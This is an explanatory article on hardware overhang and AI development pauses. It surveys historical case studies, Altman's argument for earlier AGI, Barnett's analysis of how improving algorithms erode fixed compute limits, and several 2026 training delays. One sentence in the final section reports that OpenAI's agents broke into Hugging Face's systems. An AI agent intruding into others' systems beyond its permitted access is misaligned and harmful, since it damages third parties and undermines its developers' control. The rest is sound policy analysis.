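Heninger looked for similar jumps in the history of other technologies. He used a collection of 21 case studies of technological progress and another of 135 entries, most of which record a technology's cost and production over time. In several hundred graphs, he looked for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

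The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and it did not properly resume until a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them after 1958. Speeds rose very quickly for two years after the 1963 record, then stalled again just short of the pre-war trend. The comparison is weak because few people cared enough about the record to spend much money on it. Someone might have built a jet car earlier if the record had been economically important.

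Optical cables fit the graph better, but nothing external interrupted their progress. It paused because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed only one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and invented another.

Heninger also considered the American prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during those years, so alcohol could have become much cheaper to produce by the time prohibition ended. He found no usable data on costs before and after, but Americans drank less after prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that costs fell sharply.

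In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the LessWrong discussion of the study, a reader proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as an example of overhang. The treaties limited battleships while aircraft kept improving. The reader counted a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized carrier and calculated that the American fleet grew from the equivalent of 7.3 full-sized carriers to 61.2 during the Second World War.

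Heninger then examined the total tonnage of several navies. The figures appeared to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He later decided he couldn't trust the figures, because some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Another reader objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the war it would not have had over 30 in 1945, with or without the treaty.

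Heninger concludes that AI progress could jump after a pause but would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all. He argues this partly on political grounds, since temporary bans often become permanent or give way to other restrictions. For example, American scientists stopped recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and allowed them again a year later under strict guidelines, and the rules are still stricter than before the ban. He also argues that a ban would drive away investors and students, who might not come back quickly.

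Most of the study's several hundred graphs can't test the argument, because they don't show a technology that an outside event stopped while its main input kept improving. A reader on AI Impacts' blog also pointed out that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not developers pause.

### Whether chips would keep accumulating

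Heninger doubts that compute would get cheaper at the same rate, because AI is a major market for graphics processors and the only one for Google's TPU chips. Jet engine makers, by contrast, didn't depend on sales to racing drivers.

Demand for running finished models has grown, which could support chip production even if training slowed down. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* (2026), an investment firm's response to calls for a slowdown, names better models and wider use as the two main sources of compute demand. A slowdown would threaten the first, but Invesco expects demand to keep growing because distillation will make existing capabilities cheaper and more people will use them. This forecast concerns a voluntary slowdown, which Invesco doubts the companies will seriously carry out. A complete ban could affect investment much more.

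Companies that stopped building data centres during a pause could not catch up immediately. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. This delay applies mainly to a company's total stock of chips. A company that had been using its chips to serve customers could switch many of them to training as soon as the pause ended.

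### Altman's case for starting sooner

Some people have used the same reasoning to argue for faster AI development. In a February 2023 post, reprinted on LessWrong as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman preferred AGI to arrive soon and be followed by a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual transition to more powerful successors. He argued that reaching AGI sooner makes a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang", and that a slow takeoff leaves more time to solve the safety problem.

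Altman's claim is therefore about likelihood, and he gives no figures to support it. He was also open to some limits on compute, and said in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that leading developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of compute used for new models.

The argument works best if the supply of chips grows regardless of what AI companies do, because an early AGI would then have fewer chips to run on. But AI companies influence the supply. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that Altman's plans to expand chip production contradict his reason for building AGI sooner. In a later comment on the post, the author noted that OpenAI had secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. These deals cast doubt on whether Altman still acted on the argument, but they don't refute it.

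Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument that hardware overhang is a reason to race ahead in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that needs a large share of the world's computers but is clever enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs. A thousand faster AIs could soon follow, even though no chips had been idle. They consider such efficiency gains plausible because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. If training takes more computing power than running the finished model, many chips also become free to run copies when training ends.

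One objection is that using every available chip does not close the gap between current and better software. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, and much of that saving came from better methods. Starting sooner might reduce the number of chips available to an early AGI, but better algorithms could still increase what each chip can do by just as much.

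### A fixed limit with improving algorithms

*The Closing Window* (2026), by MIRI researcher Peter Barnett, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett considers an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain number of FLOP and moves large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Better algorithms weaken such an agreement because dangerous models eventually need less compute than the limit allows, and later so little that someone could train them on a few chips outside the monitored centres.

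Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The estimates are disputed, but they show how much the useful life of a limit depends on this rate. If a model needs C FLOP today, the limit is L and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then

years until the limit admits the model = ln(C / L) / ln(g)

Suppose governments set a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP to prevent the training of models that now need 10²⁶. The last column shows when a single H100, running at top speed for a year, could train such a model, ignoring memory limits.

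| Yearly fall in compute | Time until the limit admits the model | Time until one H100 could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 7.3 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 2 years |

To keep the original margin, governments would have to lower the limit each year as fast as compute requirements fell. After three years, the limit would be 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP if requirements fell threefold a year, and 10²² FLOP if they fell tenfold. Lower limits are harder to enforce because many more computers can reach them.

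These rates come from years in which the largest training runs kept growing. Some of the fastest estimates also include distillation from larger models. Under a strict worldwide limit, developers could still distill from existing large models, but nobody could train stronger ones. Researchers would also have fewer chances to discover methods that work best at large scale. Progress under a limit could therefore be slower than in the table, even if the estimates are correct for the past.

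Developers can improve a finished model without another large training run. Barnett mentions models that become more capable by reasoning for longer, which uses computation that a limit on training would not cover. He also notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few. The proposed agreement would therefore let people keep using existing models but aim to prevent the training of dangerous ones.

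The naval treaties are a similar example. According to the reader who proposed them as a precedent, the United States responded to the weight limits by developing better technology and getting more performance from ships of the permitted size. Engineers would still know how to build the better designs if a government replaced the treaty or raised the limit. Barnett calls continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse.

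He concludes that governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview leading researchers, who are still few enough to track, though a country with a secret programme might refuse access. Restrictions on people would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### How much research a limit would stop

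A compute limit could slow algorithmic progress directly, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Barnett studied this a year earlier in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original papers gave enough information, he estimated the total operations in the experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

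Limiting researchers to either the total compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett infers that US export controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival countries much, since those countries probably have enough hardware already.

Limits on total operations and limits on hardware speed affect different research. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with less than a tenth of an H100's speed, so either limit would have allowed them. ZeRO, which divides a model's parameters and other training values among many chips' memories, needed almost no operations to test but used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, so a limit of eight H100s would have ruled it out even though a limit on operations would not. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations,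 often because they only carried out the same mathematics more efficiently.

Among algorithmic innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38). If this continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware about as fast as 1,000 H100s. At that rate, the experiments behind a typical innovation would total 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2030. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP on each training run would therefore still allow most such research for several years.

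Barnett also did not measure how much each innovation helped, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that a few innovations account for most of the gain in large training runs. The Transformer would have been possible under either limit, but the Chinchilla experiments involved over 400 models, and the final model alone was far larger than GPT-2. Scientists might still have found the Chinchilla rule later or with smaller experiments.

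Barnett's count leaves out most failed experiments, earlier work that the innovations built on, and many later tests at larger scale, so it understates how much compute the research used. But researchers were not trying to save compute, and they might have managed with less if they had to. He also suggests that scarcity could lead them to methods that work well on small computers. Stein-Perlman doubts that a limit on training would speed up algorithmic research much, because companies already have strong reasons to improve their algorithms.

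The NanoGPT contestants kept making progress with only eight H100s, but they drew on ideas published by researchers with larger machines. If a compute limit applied to only one developer, that developer could still use such ideas, but a worldwide limit would reduce the supply of them.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Developers have begun to test much shorter pauses. Altman said OpenAI had to pause its own model training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. In 2023, he had wanted AGI to arrive sooner, partly to give society that time.

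*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the training will start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei, who opposes a complete stop, called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

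Anthropic has postponed a training run but has not stopped its research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, reports that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

Six weeks of research during the delay can make up for part of the lost time. The postponed run will need about 12 per cent less compute for the same result if training efficiency improves threefold a year, or 23 per cent less if it improves tenfold. If Anthropic instead uses the same chips for as long as it had planned, it will get a better model.

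Lifland prefers limits on the compute that companies may spend on research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes that companies could use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. That would leave 5 per cent for improving capabilities, including experiments and training.

The same proposal also considers a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. They could not train new frontier models, but people could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile training data for use after the pause. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests bans on buying AI-generated data and on training with customers' data. Even these rules would not stop people from designing better algorithms without a computer and testing them later.

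Another option is to make companies wait before they use a new model in their own AI research. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait for every new model would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from one group's model, and Lifland calls the figures for the longer wait highly uncertain.
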